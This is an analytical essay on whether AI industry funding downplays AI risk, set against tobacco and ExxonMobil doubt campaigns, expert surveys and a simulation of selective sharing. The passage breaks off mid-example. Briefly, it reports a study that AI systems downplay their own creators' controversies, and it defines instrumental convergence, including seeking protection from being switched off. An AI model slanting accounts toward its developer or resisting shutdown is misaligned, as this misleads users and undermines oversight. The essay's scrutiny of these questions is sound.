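# Industry money and the downplaying of AI risk in public debate

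## How a debate can fail toward too little alarm

The public debate over AI risk concerns how much harm artificial intelligence may do and what governments should do to prevent it. The disputed harms range from discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy to a catastrophic loss of control over systems more capable than people. Much of the money behind the debate comes from parties with a stake in it. AI companies and their investors pay for lobbying, research and election campaigns, and donors who made their fortunes in technology support many of the groups that warn about AI. Some critics accuse the industry of copying tobacco companies, which paid to make the link between smoking and cancer look unsettled. Others accuse the people who warn of catastrophe of frightening the public for their own ends. Both accusations assume a view of how honest debate should work, usually called the marketplace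 of ideas.

### The marketplace of ideas and what it needs

The marketplace of ideas is the view that open competition between claims tends to let the better supported ones win. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. put it in commercial terms in a 1919 US Supreme Court dissent, writing that the best test of truth is a thought's power "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market". John Milton and John Stuart Mill, to whom writers often trace the metaphor, described a contest between truth and falsehood rather than a market, as Herzog (2024) points out in *Citizen Knowledge*. In *The competition of ideas* (2001), the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Robert Goodin, who reject the metaphor, explain the policy argument that usually comes with it, which is that if good ideas drive out bad ones unaided, a state that censors some ideas or promotes others only gets in the way.

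Competition between claims sorts true from false only if someone can check them and someone can carry the results to the public. *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004) assigns these tasks to the press, independent experts and opposition parties, and argues that all three failed before the 2003 Iraq War, the usual example of an exaggerated threat. Part of Kaufmann's explanation concerns the special authority of a president, but the rest applies to any debate with a dominant party. Whoever holds the inside information can publish only the favourable part. Reporters who depend on a source for access have a reason not to offend it. Committed think tanks can answer any expert with another of apparently equal standing, and most of the public cannot tell which one is qualified or disinterested. Kaufmann's explanation was challenged, and *Selling the Market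 Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann, 2005) sets out competing accounts of the marketplace's role.

Partial control of information may mislead people more than complete control. The political scientist Jack Snyder made this argument about new democracies in *From Voting to Violence* (2000). People discount news when they know the state controls all of it, but when there is a little competition, they believe more of what they hear and miss the distortion. AI companies have this kind of partial control. Outsiders can study the products companies release, but *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) stresses that the companies regulation would affect also do much of the research regulators would rely on.

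Philosophers have deeper doubts about the marketplace metaphor. Herzog observes that people who share an idea still have it, unlike people who sell goods, and that some beliefs are so central to a person's identity that the person won't give them up for better ones. Markets are good at giving different customers different things, but truth is the same for everyone, so a debate that gives each group the version it prefers has failed even if every group is satisfied. Participants with more money also have more chances to put their ideas in front of others.

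What audiences want also matters. In *Post-Truth Politics and the Competition of Ideas*, Moore (2023) discusses Daniel Williams's proposal that people look for respectable reasons to believe what they would like to believe anyway, and that writers and broadcasters compete to supply these rationalizations. Williams takes some comfort from how hard good rationalizations are to produce. Moore thinks this is complacent, because their quality depends on how demanding the audience is. In the AI debate, this demand could favor either reassurance or alarm. Someone who owns shares in an AI company is likely to want arguments that the technology is safe. But a story about machines destroying humanity can also appeal to audiences because it is dramatic, and Herzog lists drama as well as reassurance among the things people may seek instead of truth.

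### Threat inflation and threat deflation

Security scholars have mostly studied debates that fail toward too much alarm. Threat inflation means creating more concern about a danger than a disinterested reading of the evidence would justify. It is common in politics. *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg 2025) describes a long bipartisan tradition in the United States of persuading people through fear. Threat inflation need not involve lying. A chapter on US defence politics from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of a skier on a beginners' slope in New Hampshire who hears about helicopter skiers buried by avalanches in the Canadian Rockies. The account may be entirely true, but the skier still gets a false idea of the danger because the speaker has left out how unlikely an avalanche is on that slope.

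Threat deflation, the reverse of threat inflation, means creating less concern than a disinterested reading of the evidence would justify. For example, a guide who tells skiers bound for the Rockies that most skiers never meet an avalanche is saying something true but leaving out the avalanche risk in the Rockies.

Kaufmann gives four marks of threat inflation, any one of which is enough. Each has a counterpart on the other side.

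| Kaufmann's mark of threat inflation | Counterpart for threat deflation |
|---|---|
| Claims of danger beyond the range that disinterested experts would find plausible | Assurances of safety beyond that range |
| Worst-case assertions on many factual questions that have little to do with one another | Best-case assertions on many such questions, for instance that progress will stall, that capable systems will be easy to control and that existing law covers any harm |
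| A double standard for evidence that favours the worst case | Demanding proof of danger while accepting thin evidence of safety |
| Circular reasoning, in which two unproved claims each serve as evidence for the other | Inferring that a product is safe because a responsible company released it, and that the company is responsible because its products are safe |

It is hard to judge claims about AI by comparing them with expert opinion, because competent people disagree so widely that few claims fall outside the range. A pattern across unrelated questions is better evidence of bias. One optimistic claim may be an honest judgement, but a speaker who is optimistic on every question where optimism favours fewer rules has probably chosen the conclusion first. The same reasoning applies to a safety advocate who takes the most pessimistic view on every question.

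The Cato chapter uses the economist Mancur Olson's work on collective action to explain when threats will be inflated or deflated. Olson's work explains why small groups with a lot at stake tend to defeat large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Gathering information and organising take time and money, so only people who stand to gain or lose heavily will bother. Defence spending brings concentrated benefits to the military and its suppliers while its cost is spread thinly over taxpayers, so the chapter predicts inflated threats and expensive responses. It predicts the opposite when responding to a danger has concentrated costs and diffuse benefits. Such threats "may provoke little response", and export industries, for example, might downplay a foreign danger if the response would close off a market.

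Rules for advanced AI look much like that case. A handful of companies would bear most of the cost and could estimate it closely. Everyone would benefit from a somewhat lower chance of disaster, but nobody could point to a disaster that the rules had prevented. If the companies used their money to keep concern low and the other side lacked the means to answer, the result would be a reverse marketplace failure, in which threat deflation goes uncorrected.

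The theory shows little more than that industry has a motive to downplay AI risk. The chapter also counts moral fervour as a concentrated interest, which is why a committed minority can have influence out of proportion to its size, and some of the people who fear AI are very committed. Where costs and benefits are both concentrated, the theory predicts controversy and a balanced response. Nor does the public always react as the interested parties would like. Companies had money to lose in both genetically modified food and nuclear power, but Mueller (2015), in *The Dangers of Alarmism*, notes that Americans stayed calm about the first while becoming very wary of the second, and that the French see it very differently.

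### Baum's forecast of 2018

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research group, applied the tobacco precedent to AI before the current dispute began. *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (Baum, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of doubt about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. Intellectual scepticism is meant to improve understanding of the subject, while politicised scepticism is public doubt voiced to reach some other goal, such as avoiding regulation. A single statement can serve both purposes, and the distinction depends on the speaker's aim, which outsiders can seldom observe directly.

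Baum gave three reasons to think AI was vulnerable to the tobacco strategy. The large corporations that might build superintelligence would have a strong financial motive to avoid restrictions. There was already plenty of honest scepticism for them to exploit. And because the technology had no precedent, uncertainty about it would be hard to resolve, even among scholars with no political aims.

Baum also thought that a campaign, if one came, could work better than earlier ones. Outside scientists assessed the risk of smoking, whereas the people who know most about AI are often the people building it, and restrictions would affect them and their employers. Some of the companies also run the search engines and social networks where the public learns about AI. AI systems have since become another such channel. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) reports that some of them downplay their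 own creators' controversies more than those of other companies, although developers including Anthropic and OpenAI have published commitments to even-handedness. The finding supports Baum's point about channels, but it concerns company controversies rather than the risks of AI, so it doesn't show that anyone has used these channels to play down danger.

In Baum's other type of politicised scepticism, academics might play down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation and funding rather than corporate profits. Early AI researchers made grand predictions that failed, and after the critical Lighthill report of 1973 the British Science Research Council slashed its support for the field. Researchers who remembered such episodes had reason to dislike talk of superhuman machines, which might raise hopes and lead to another collapse. Baum judged this motive weaker in 2018, when AI was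 succeeding and its researchers had plenty of work, but thought it could return in a slump.

Baum found little sign of this at the time. Sceptics were not running advertising campaigns or other expensive operations, and most did not attack the scholars who expressed concern. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni published a quotation comparing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had warned about superintelligence, to Donald Trump, but apologised in a postscript. Eric Schmidt of Alphabet and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had expressed doubts that suited their companies' interests. However, a survey of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to reason across many domains, had found only two that dismissed the risks. In his companion paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), Baum likewise saw "only hints" of such behaviour by AI corporations.

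This makes the 2018 paper useful as a forecast that can be checked against later events. Baum noted that industries generally promote doubt only when profits are at stake, and that nobody yet knew how profitable the most advanced AI would be. If it became very profitable and regulation threatened the profits, he expected companies to be highly motivated to resist, and he thought they could afford campaigns as large as those of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries. Paid advertising, funded intermediaries and personal attacks on people who warn of AI risk would support his forecast, while their absence in an industry with large profits at stake would count against it. He also allowed that companies might instead profess concern to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment.

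Baum accepted that the sceptics might be right, since superintelligence might never come or might prove harmless, and that regulation could do more harm than good. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, took up Baum's distinction less cautiously in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He lists conflicts of interest among the causes of scepticism, along with the wrong kind of expertise and ignorance of the literature, and defines "AI risk denial" as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus. But Baum had written three years earlier that no consensus on superintelligence existed, and the one Yampolskiy invokes is largely that of the AI safety community, whose members tend to have joined it because they were worried. Anyone who uses the word "denial" on that basis has judged the sceptics wrong before considering their arguments.

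### Who is arguing

Some companies, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build advanced AI while their leaders publicly warn of catastrophic risk. Anthropic says it does this because developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. Other companies and investors, including Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, oppose most AI regulation. They argue that it would slow useful inventions and protect established firms from new competitors. The more ardent of them are accelerationists, who believe AI should develop faster and with few legal limits. A company can belong to both groups, warning about AI in general while lobbying against a particular bill.

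Safety advocates want rules or restraint because advanced AI might cause catastrophic harm. They include academics such as the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, as well as campaigning organisations and their donors. Some work for, or take money from, the companies they want to restrain.

Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru prioritize present harms involving discrimination, surveillance, copyright and working conditions. Many of them think talk of extinction helps the industry. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) collects their reasons: such talk makes products sound powerful, attracts investment and lets executives dominate policy discussions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies that companies behave this way in any profitable market, and that a wider range of risks strengthens the case for regulating now. It concedes that discussion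 could distract people if it covered only abstract future systems and explicitly played down present harms.

Independent sceptics, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, doubt the catastrophic scenarios on their merits and have no evident financial stake in the answer. Most of the sceptics in Baum's survey appeared to have no industry ties. Independent sceptics make paid influence harder to measure, because a company can quote them without having paid them.

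### Five tests

If someone stands to gain from a claim about AI risk, that is a reason to check the claim more carefully, but it has no bearing on whether the claim is true. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* suggested that the spectre of an all-powerful machine benefits technology firms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) objects that the editorial impugned the motives of leading scientists instead of weighing what they said. The objection is sound, and it applies to the industry's spokesmen as much as to its critics, since a lobbyist who says that a bill would accomplish nothing may be right.

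*Big Bang, Low Bar* goes on to argue that the bar for taking an extreme risk seriously should be low, and the bar for dismissing it very high. This seems to conflict with the Cato chapter, which holds that the standard way to inflate a threat is to describe vivid possibilities without giving their probabilities. The two positions are compatible if the low bar applies to investigating a danger and taking precautions, but not to describing an unlikely disaster as likely.

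Someone judging the debate therefore needs five kinds of evidence, and should ask for them from every camp. The first is spending, because it is the easiest to count. Spending shows who could shape a debate, but companies also lobby over taxes, energy and government contracts, and a large budget may buy little influence. Share of voice, meaning who appears in the news and before legislators, is closer to what the public hears. But one camp may appear more often because it has more expertise or is more newsworthy, and equal coverage can mislead when the evidence favors one side.

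The accuracy of statements is the only one of the five that measures deflation or inflation directly, by comparing statements with the evidence available at the time. It is harder to apply to the many claims about AI that concern the future. *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* separates claims that are already clearly false from those that may later prove false. Its example of a clear falsehood is Pinker's remark that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build artificial general intelligence, when the survey had counted 45 projects. Pinker was not speaking for an AI company, so the example also shows that a claim can be inaccurate without industry money behind it.

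Withheld evidence distinguishes deceit from error, because a company cannot claim honest disagreement if it reassures the public while its own tests suggest danger. But successful concealment leaves no evidence to find, so failing to find any proves little. The remaining test is effect, meaning whether laws or opinions changed and whether the campaign changed them. A campaign can fail, as Mueller's examples suggest, and legislators can reject a bill for reasons unrelated to who paid for advertisements against it.

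A finding of reverse marketplace failure requires a better funded side, statements that understate the danger, an audience that hears them without adequate correction, and some effect on what people believe or governments do. A well-funded campaign based on true claims does not qualify, and neither does a falsehood that the other side promptly corrects. The same tests apply to safety advocates, though companies have more to withhold because they run experiments on systems that nobody else can examine. Advocates work mostly from published material, so for them the question is whether they left out research they knew about.

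## What tobacco and fossil-fuel companies did, and how far AI is alike

Industry-funded doubt is uncertainty about a product's harms that companies pay to promote in order to delay regulation. American cigarette makers used this tactic for decades and planned it in internal documents that later became public. Whistle-blowers leaked some of the industry's documents in the mid-1990s, and legal settlements in 1998 forced the release of millions more, according to Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* (2013). Critics of other industries usually have much less internal evidence to work with.

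### Tobacco

Two surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, published a paper linking smoking with lung cancer in 1939, and at least five epidemiological studies had appeared by late 1953. That December, the heads of the main US cigarette companies met to plan a response. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the public relations executive John W. Hill persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. In 1954 the companies published a full-page "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers. They told readers there was too little evidence to call smoking a cause of any disease, and promised to pay for independent research and disclose the results. They founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, to do this.

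Much of this account comes from the US Justice Department, which sued the companies for racketeering in 1999. Before the verdict, Gottlieb, Sweda and Guardino (2005) summarised the arguments in *The United States Government's Racketeering Lawsuit against the Cigarette Industry*, written for a legal consortium that supports tobacco control. Defence lawyers denied that the executives who met in 1953 intended to defraud anyone. They also argued that it was reasonable in the 1960s to say the link with disease was unproven. In her final opinion, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Judge Kessler (2006) found a scheme to defraud consumers in most of the areas the government alleged. She held most of the large manufacturers liable but, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, cleared the smallest defendant, Liggett. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in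 2009.

Kessler's findings matter for any comparison with AI because they show that a company can deceive people about a danger before scientists have settled the question. She placed the scientific consensus in 1964, when the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes disease, and found that the evidence had been growing since 1953. But she dated the companies' joint campaign of false denial to the 1950s, because their internal documents showed that they already recognised the link.

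In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of the cigarette company Brown & Williamson, wrote a memo on the damage that the coming Surgeon General's report might do. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* presents it as evidence that top executives knew of the dangers by then. The company's 1969 proposal, which contains the sentence "Doubt is our product", is more famous. Its writer has not been identified, but SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, an article in a wiki about corporate public relations, makes an educated guess that it was a brand marketing supervisor. The proposal was to print editorial text about smoking and health in cigarette advertisements, and the company later tested such advertisements for its Kool brand on focus groups.

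The 1969 proposal is weaker evidence of bad faith than its fame suggests. A paper filed next to it lists the project's objectives, including removing the "false conviction" that cigarettes cause lung cancer. Some of the marketing staff may have believed the conviction was false, or at least kept up that belief among themselves. The proposal is good evidence of the method, though. In a 1972 memo that SourceWatch reproduces, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, described the method more exactly as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", which can be done without telling an outright lie.

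The companies also used research to create doubt. They told the public that their research committee would find out whether smoking caused lung cancer, but Bero cites internal documents showing that they set it up for public relations. From 1966, industry lawyers directly made many of the committee's funding decisions, and between 1972 and 1991 it awarded at least $14.6 million to "special projects" chosen by lawyers. The lawyers funded studies of other possible influences on health, such as genes, stress and low-protein diets. In 1978 Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote that special projects also helped find scientists who might testify in lawsuits or before legislators. In *Inventing conflicts of interest*, Brandt (2012) argues that the whole campaign depended on creating such ties between industry and academics.

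The industry often hid these ties. Philip Morris bought a German laboratory in 1970 and appointed a Swedish professor, Ragnar Rylander, to coordinate its work. He reported the findings to company executives, who decided which ones to release. The unpublished studies included evidence that the smoke drifting off a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. The companies also wanted to discredit an influential 1981 Japanese study that had linked lung cancer in non-smoking wives to their husbands' smoking. They paid for a rival study meant to show that some of these wives had really been smokers. A law firm managed the project, and an industry consultant published it under his name alone. He acknowledged money from tobacco companies in the article, but the acknowledgement did not identify who had designed and supervised the work. One of the original Japanese investigators,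 who still had the data, later reported that the published analysis left out results that did not fit and that the full data changed the conclusion.

Outsiders can sometimes detect industry influence without internal company documents. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews of the research on passive smoking. Of the 31 reviews by authors with tobacco industry affiliations, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the 75 by other authors. Affiliation was the only factor associated with this conclusion after allowing for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status. The odds of concluding that passive smoking was not harmful were 88 times higher for reviews by affiliated authors (95% confidence interval 16 to 477).

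That figure is an odds ratio. It compares odds, here roughly 29 to 2 against 10 to 65, and is much larger than a ratio of probabilities would be. About 94% of the industry-affiliated reviews found no harm, against 13% of the others, which makes them about seven times as likely to find no harm. People often misreport this as about ninety times. The gap is still large, but it doesn't show whether the money changed anyone's mind or whether the companies chose authors who already agreed with them. Ten reviews by unaffiliated authors also found no harm, so people could reach the industry's conclusion without industry ties.

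Some industry studies were sound. Bero notes that research across several industries shows no consistent link between sponsorship and the quality of a study's methods, although sponsored studies tend to favour the sponsor. When tobacco companies attacked the US Environmental Protection Agency's assessment of passive smoking, some of their criticisms were valid and the agency improved the report in response, though the volume of their comments probably delayed it. The industry could mislead by choosing which questions to fund and which results to publish. Mathematical models of this strategy show that it can work even when every study is honest.

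### Fossil fuels

The best evidence about what an oil company knew is quantitative. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications by scientists at Exxon and, after the 1999 merger, ExxonMobil. They found 16 temperature projections made between 1977 and 2003 and compared them with the warming that followed. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of them, usually with academic colleagues, and took the other four projections from outside sources.

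Ten of the 16 projections, or 63%, were statistically consistent with later temperatures. Correcting for differences between assumed and actual greenhouse gas levels raises the share to 75%. The highest figure, 83%, comes from counting each graph or table once instead of counting each scenario within it. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C in academic and government models of the period. Supran and colleagues conclude that Exxon knew as much about global warming as independent scientists did.

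Exxon's public statements were very different. A manager wrote in 1988 that the company's position should be to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change announced that it could detect a human effect on the climate. Five years later Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had caused significant warming. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models were not good enough. In a 1982 projection that managers circulated as proprietary information, Exxon had put the difference in warming at 1.3°C.

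Tillerson may have sincerely distrusted a projection that was 33 years old, and the comparison cannot prove what any executive believed. Five of the 12 documents containing projections were peer-reviewed papers, so a careful reader could have compared the company's published science with its advertisements. Supran and Oreskes disclose that they have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and have supported divestment campaigns. Anyone can check their work, since the projections and temperature records are public.

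Groups that opposed action on climate change had funders besides oil companies. In *Institutionalizing Delay* (2014), the sociologist Robert Brulle traced the funding of 91 such groups in the United States. Conservative foundations supplied most of the grants he could trace, and a growing share passed through a fund that concealed the original donors. The groups' combined income averaged a little over $900 million a year between 2003 and 2010, and some journalists wrongly reported that they spent nearly a billion dollars a year fighting climate policy. Many were general conservative think tanks that also worked on taxes, schools and foreign policy, and Brulle could not tell how much of their income went to climate. It would be easy to make the same mistake with AI by counting the entire income of groups that also work on other issues.

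Brulle's later study, *The Climate Lobby* (2018), used lobbying disclosures, which are more relevant here. He estimated that organizations spent more than $2 billion lobbying the US Congress on climate legislation between 2000 and 2016. Fossil-fuel companies, utilities and transport companies were the biggest spenders, and together they outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one.

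Journalists helped to spread doubt without being paid for it. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to warming and the view that natural variation could explain it. Another 35% presented both sides but emphasised the human contribution. Reporters were following an ordinary professional norm of balance, but their coverage gave readers the false impression that scientists were evenly divided. Giving both sides equal space is accurate when experts really are divided.

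### What separated these campaigns from ordinary advocacy

Companies and their trade associations are entitled to argue only their own side. Bero observes that public health groups also choose and interpret evidence to suit their positions, typically by emphasising harm. But the tobacco and fossil-fuel campaigns were worse than one-sided in four ways, each of which has a possible equivalent in AI.

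| Feature | Its effect on the public | What would count as the same thing in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge that contradicts public statements | People think a question is open when the company's own experts believe they have answered it | A company's unpublished tests point to a serious danger while its lobbyists tell legislators that no evidence of danger exists |
| Hidden sponsors | People cannot allow for the speaker's interest | An academic, think tank or online personality argues against AI rules without revealing payment from an AI company or investor |
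| Research funded to order | The funder picks the questions and publishes the convenient answers | Lawyers or lobbyists choose which safety studies to fund and shelve unwelcome results |
| An outside consensus to contradict | People hear of a controversy that independent experts have already resolved | A company disputes a finding about AI that independent researchers broadly accept |

An honest scientist may contradict a consensus, but the consensus lets outsiders recognise a misleading statement when they hear it. Without one, they have to find out what the company privately believed, which took about forty years in the tobacco case.

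A safety group that hid its donors, or commissioned experiments and withheld the reassuring results, would also be misleading the public. Bero expected most documented campaigns to be corporate, partly because companies can better afford them. That assumption is weaker for AI, where some safety advocates have very rich donors.

### The case for likeness

AI companies have the same motive to downplay risks as tobacco and oil companies, and they have more control over the evidence. Any university could study the atmosphere that Exxon's scientists studied, but outsiders cannot examine an unreleased AI model unless its developer allows it.

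The tobacco chronology also weakens the most common reply, that scientists have reached no consensus on catastrophic AI risk, because they had reached none on smoking in 1954 either. If AI is now at the same stage, with evidence growing and companies reading it more closely than anyone else, waiting for a consensus would give the AI industry the same delay that cigarette makers paid for.

AI catastrophe is only a forecast, but that is a weak reason to dismiss it, because global warming was largely a forecast in 1977 too. Between 1979 and 1985, Exxon's scientists estimated when the human effect on climate would stand out from natural variation. Their median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. They were right about a danger that nobody could yet observe, and a company that had dismissed their work as speculation would have been badly wrong.

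Some harms of AI are already happening. Researchers can count cases of fraud, measure discrimination in automated decisions and study the health of people who use chatbots heavily. A company that collected such figures privately and denied the harm publicly would be acting much as tobacco companies did. The comparison is therefore stronger for present harms than for extinction, although people who warn of extinction use it more often than might be expected.

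### The case against likeness

The strongest evidence that AI companies differ from tobacco companies is what their heads have said in public. In 1954 the tobacco companies took out newspaper advertisements telling smokers that the evidence of harm was insufficient. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. No cigarette executive of the 1950s did anything comparable. AI developers also publish safety tests with some of their models, including embarrassing results.

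These three companies have publicly warned of a danger, so it is hard to accuse them of concealing that they see one. They could still make misleading statements about particular models or bills, and Baum acknowledged in 2018 that companies might claim to be concerned in order to avoid regulation. Exxon's scientists published accurate papers while its executives cast doubt on the science. Similarly, an AI company's researchers could describe a risk in a technical report while its lobbyists told legislators that the risk was imaginary. But a company that believes in the danger can honestly oppose a bill that it thinks would not reduce it. The warnings are also not evidence about companies and investors whose leaders did not sign them, some of whom call the fear of extinction baseless.

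Expert opinion on AI is far less settled than opinion on smoking was after 1964. The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) by Katja Grace and colleagues, collected answers in late 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% or 10% chance, depending on the wording of the question, that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. About two thirds thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

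There are reasons to be cautious about those numbers. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and people who build AI systems have no proven skill at forecasting AI's effects on society. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, has received money from donors who worry about catastrophic risk. Answers also changed with the wording of the questions, which suggests that many respondents had no firm estimate. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, so researchers' opinions may have changed.

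A smaller survey, Severin Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), helps to explain the disagreement. Of the 111 AI experts surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because not knowing the arguments leads to scepticism, as safety advocates can claim, or because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety.

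The surveys do support a limited standard for judging public claims. Someone who says catastrophe is unlikely agrees with a large part of the field, and quoting that person isn't spreading false doubt. It is wrong to say either that no serious researcher worries about catastrophe or that researchers agree it is probable. More than half of Grace's respondents thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted about several nearer harms, including the spread of false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality. A company that dismissed those harms would be further from expert opinion than one that dismissed extinction.

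Exxon's scientists worked from well-understood physics, and their models gave a temperature, a date and a margin of error that later measurements could test. Estimates of extinction risk from AI rest mostly on judgement. No agreed model produces the 5% figure, and reaching 2050 without a catastrophe would not show whether it was too high. An executive who doubts such a number both privately and publicly may be mistaken, but isn't hiding a calculation like Exxon's.

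Expert opinion and public warnings alone suggest that catastrophic AI risk differs from the tobacco and fossil-fuel cases in what companies privately knew and how far outside experts agreed. Hidden sponsorship and research commissioned to support a chosen conclusion could still be present in AI, whatever the true level of risk.

### Oreskes and the technology companies

The historian Naomi Oreskes helped popularise the tobacco comparison. She and Erik Conway wrote *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), about a small group of physicists who disputed the science on both tobacco and climate. In March 2025 she appeared on *Your Undivided Attention*, a podcast whose hosts campaign for changes to the technology industry, in an episode called "Weaponizing Uncertainty: How Tech is Recycling Big Tobacco's Playbook". Oreskes explained how the older campaigns worked, and one of the hosts brought up social media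 companies. He suggested that such companies call for more research, or pay for programmes to educate parents, to draw attention away from their own products. The subtitle should therefore not be read as a finding by Oreskes that AI companies have run a tobacco-style campaign.

Her account is still useful for judging them. She regards stubborn contrarians as a normal part of science and does not object to their doubts as such. She became suspicious of the physicists because they disputed subjects far outside their expertise, with unusual aggression, and in newspapers and business magazines instead of scientific journals. These signs are less useful for AI, because people on every side argue in podcasts, essays and newspaper columns. No single discipline has the expertise to settle the question either, so a philosopher who warns of extinction and an investor who ridicules the warning are both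 somewhat outside their own fields.

Oreskes also found that the physicists acted mainly from ideology. In their papers, they worried that regulating tobacco would lead by degrees to the loss of other freedoms, and they rarely discussed in private whether smoking caused cancer. The tobacco industry made the same appeal to freedom in its advertising. Many accelerationists sincerely hold similar views about regulation. A person can therefore serve an industry's campaign without lying for money. Such work would be politicised scepticism under Baum's definition, since it aims to prevent regulation, but treating it as bribery would be a mistake.

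She makes a related point about calls for more research. President George H. W. Bush set up a large climate research programme around 1990. She does not think this was necessarily malicious, but it added to the impression that it was too early to act. Scientists readily agree that more research is needed, because it nearly always is. When an AI company calls for more research, it is useful to ask whether the company also proposes anything for governments to do in the meantime, and whether it gives outside researchers access to its systems.

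### How people misuse the comparison

Not every sceptic is a merchant of doubt. Even on passive smoking, where the tobacco industry's influence was overwhelming, ten reviews without industry affiliations found no harm. Experts disagree much more about AI, so honest sceptics are more common. A sceptic who is wrongly accused can hardly refute the charge, because people cannot prove that nobody has influenced them. Anyone who makes the charge should therefore be able to point to a payment, a concealed interest or a contradiction between what the speaker says in public and in private.

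It is also a mistake to require leaked memos before suspecting a company. The tobacco companies planned their campaign in 1953, and their internal papers started to reach the public in the mid-1990s. Exxon's scientists were warning executives by 1977, and journalists uncovered the documents in 2015. If regulators had waited for internal proof, neither industry would have come under suspicion for about four decades. Companies can also avoid creating such proof. In 1986 a Brown & Williamson lawyer advised that an affiliated company should stop producing information abroad that could help people suing it. A careful company today, having learned from these disclosures, might not commission any study whose result could be used against it in court.

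Public evidence can justify suspicion much earlier. Barnes and Bero needed only published reviews of passive smoking and their authors' affiliations, and someone could compare the conclusions of AI risk reviews with their authors' funding in the same way. The results would be harder to interpret than they were for passive smoking, because researchers who think AI is safe may be more willing to join an AI company, and those who fear it may seek out safety organisations. The two groups would then differ even if no employer influenced anyone. A fair comparison would need authors with no ties to either side and, ideally, the funded authors' opinions from before and after they took the money.

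## How selected evidence misleads careful readers

Much of the research that tobacco companies promoted was genuine, so a reader who checked each study for fraud or bad methods could have found nothing wrong and still been misled. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer simulation to see how far this can go. It is hard to tell from the historical record, because smoking was part of ordinary American life and the companies also gave money to politicians, so policy might have changed slowly even without propaganda. In a simulation, researchers can remove the propagandist and see what changes.

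### The model

The simulated scientists choose between two actions, A and B, which might stand for an established treatment and a new one. They all know that A succeeds half the time. They don't know whether B succeeds at a rate of 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, where ε (epsilon) is a small number such as 0.1. The modellers set the rate to 0.5 + ε, so B is better.

Each scientist starts with a random credence, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely they think it is that B is the better action. In every round, scientists with a credence above 0.5 try B a fixed number of times, and the others use A, which teaches them nothing new. Scientists share their results with their contacts, who may be two neighbours in a ring or the whole community. Everyone then revises their credence by Bayes' rule, which counts a result in favour of whichever hypothesis made it more likely. The run ends when all the scientists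 have stopped trying B or all are more than 99% sure that B is better.

Weatherall and colleagues added policy makers and a propagandist to this older design. The policy makers listen to some of the scientists but do no experiments and influence nobody. They start sceptical, with credences below 0.5. The propagandist sees every scientist's results, can reach every policy maker and wants them to prefer A.

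The propagandist's simplest method is selective sharing, which means passing on only the real research results that suit one side. Here, those are the results in which B succeeded in fewer than half of its trials. The propagandist doesn't invent, alter or pay for any results, or interfere with the scientists' work. Even so, under many settings the scientists correctly agreed that B was better, while the policy makers became nearly certain that A was.

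### A worked example

Suppose B succeeds 60% of the time, the rival hypothesis puts its success rate at 40%, and 20 scientists each try B ten times per round. The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the 60% hypothesis is true, because the effects of separate experiments can be added together. Zero means even odds, and a positive number means the 60% hypothesis is more likely.

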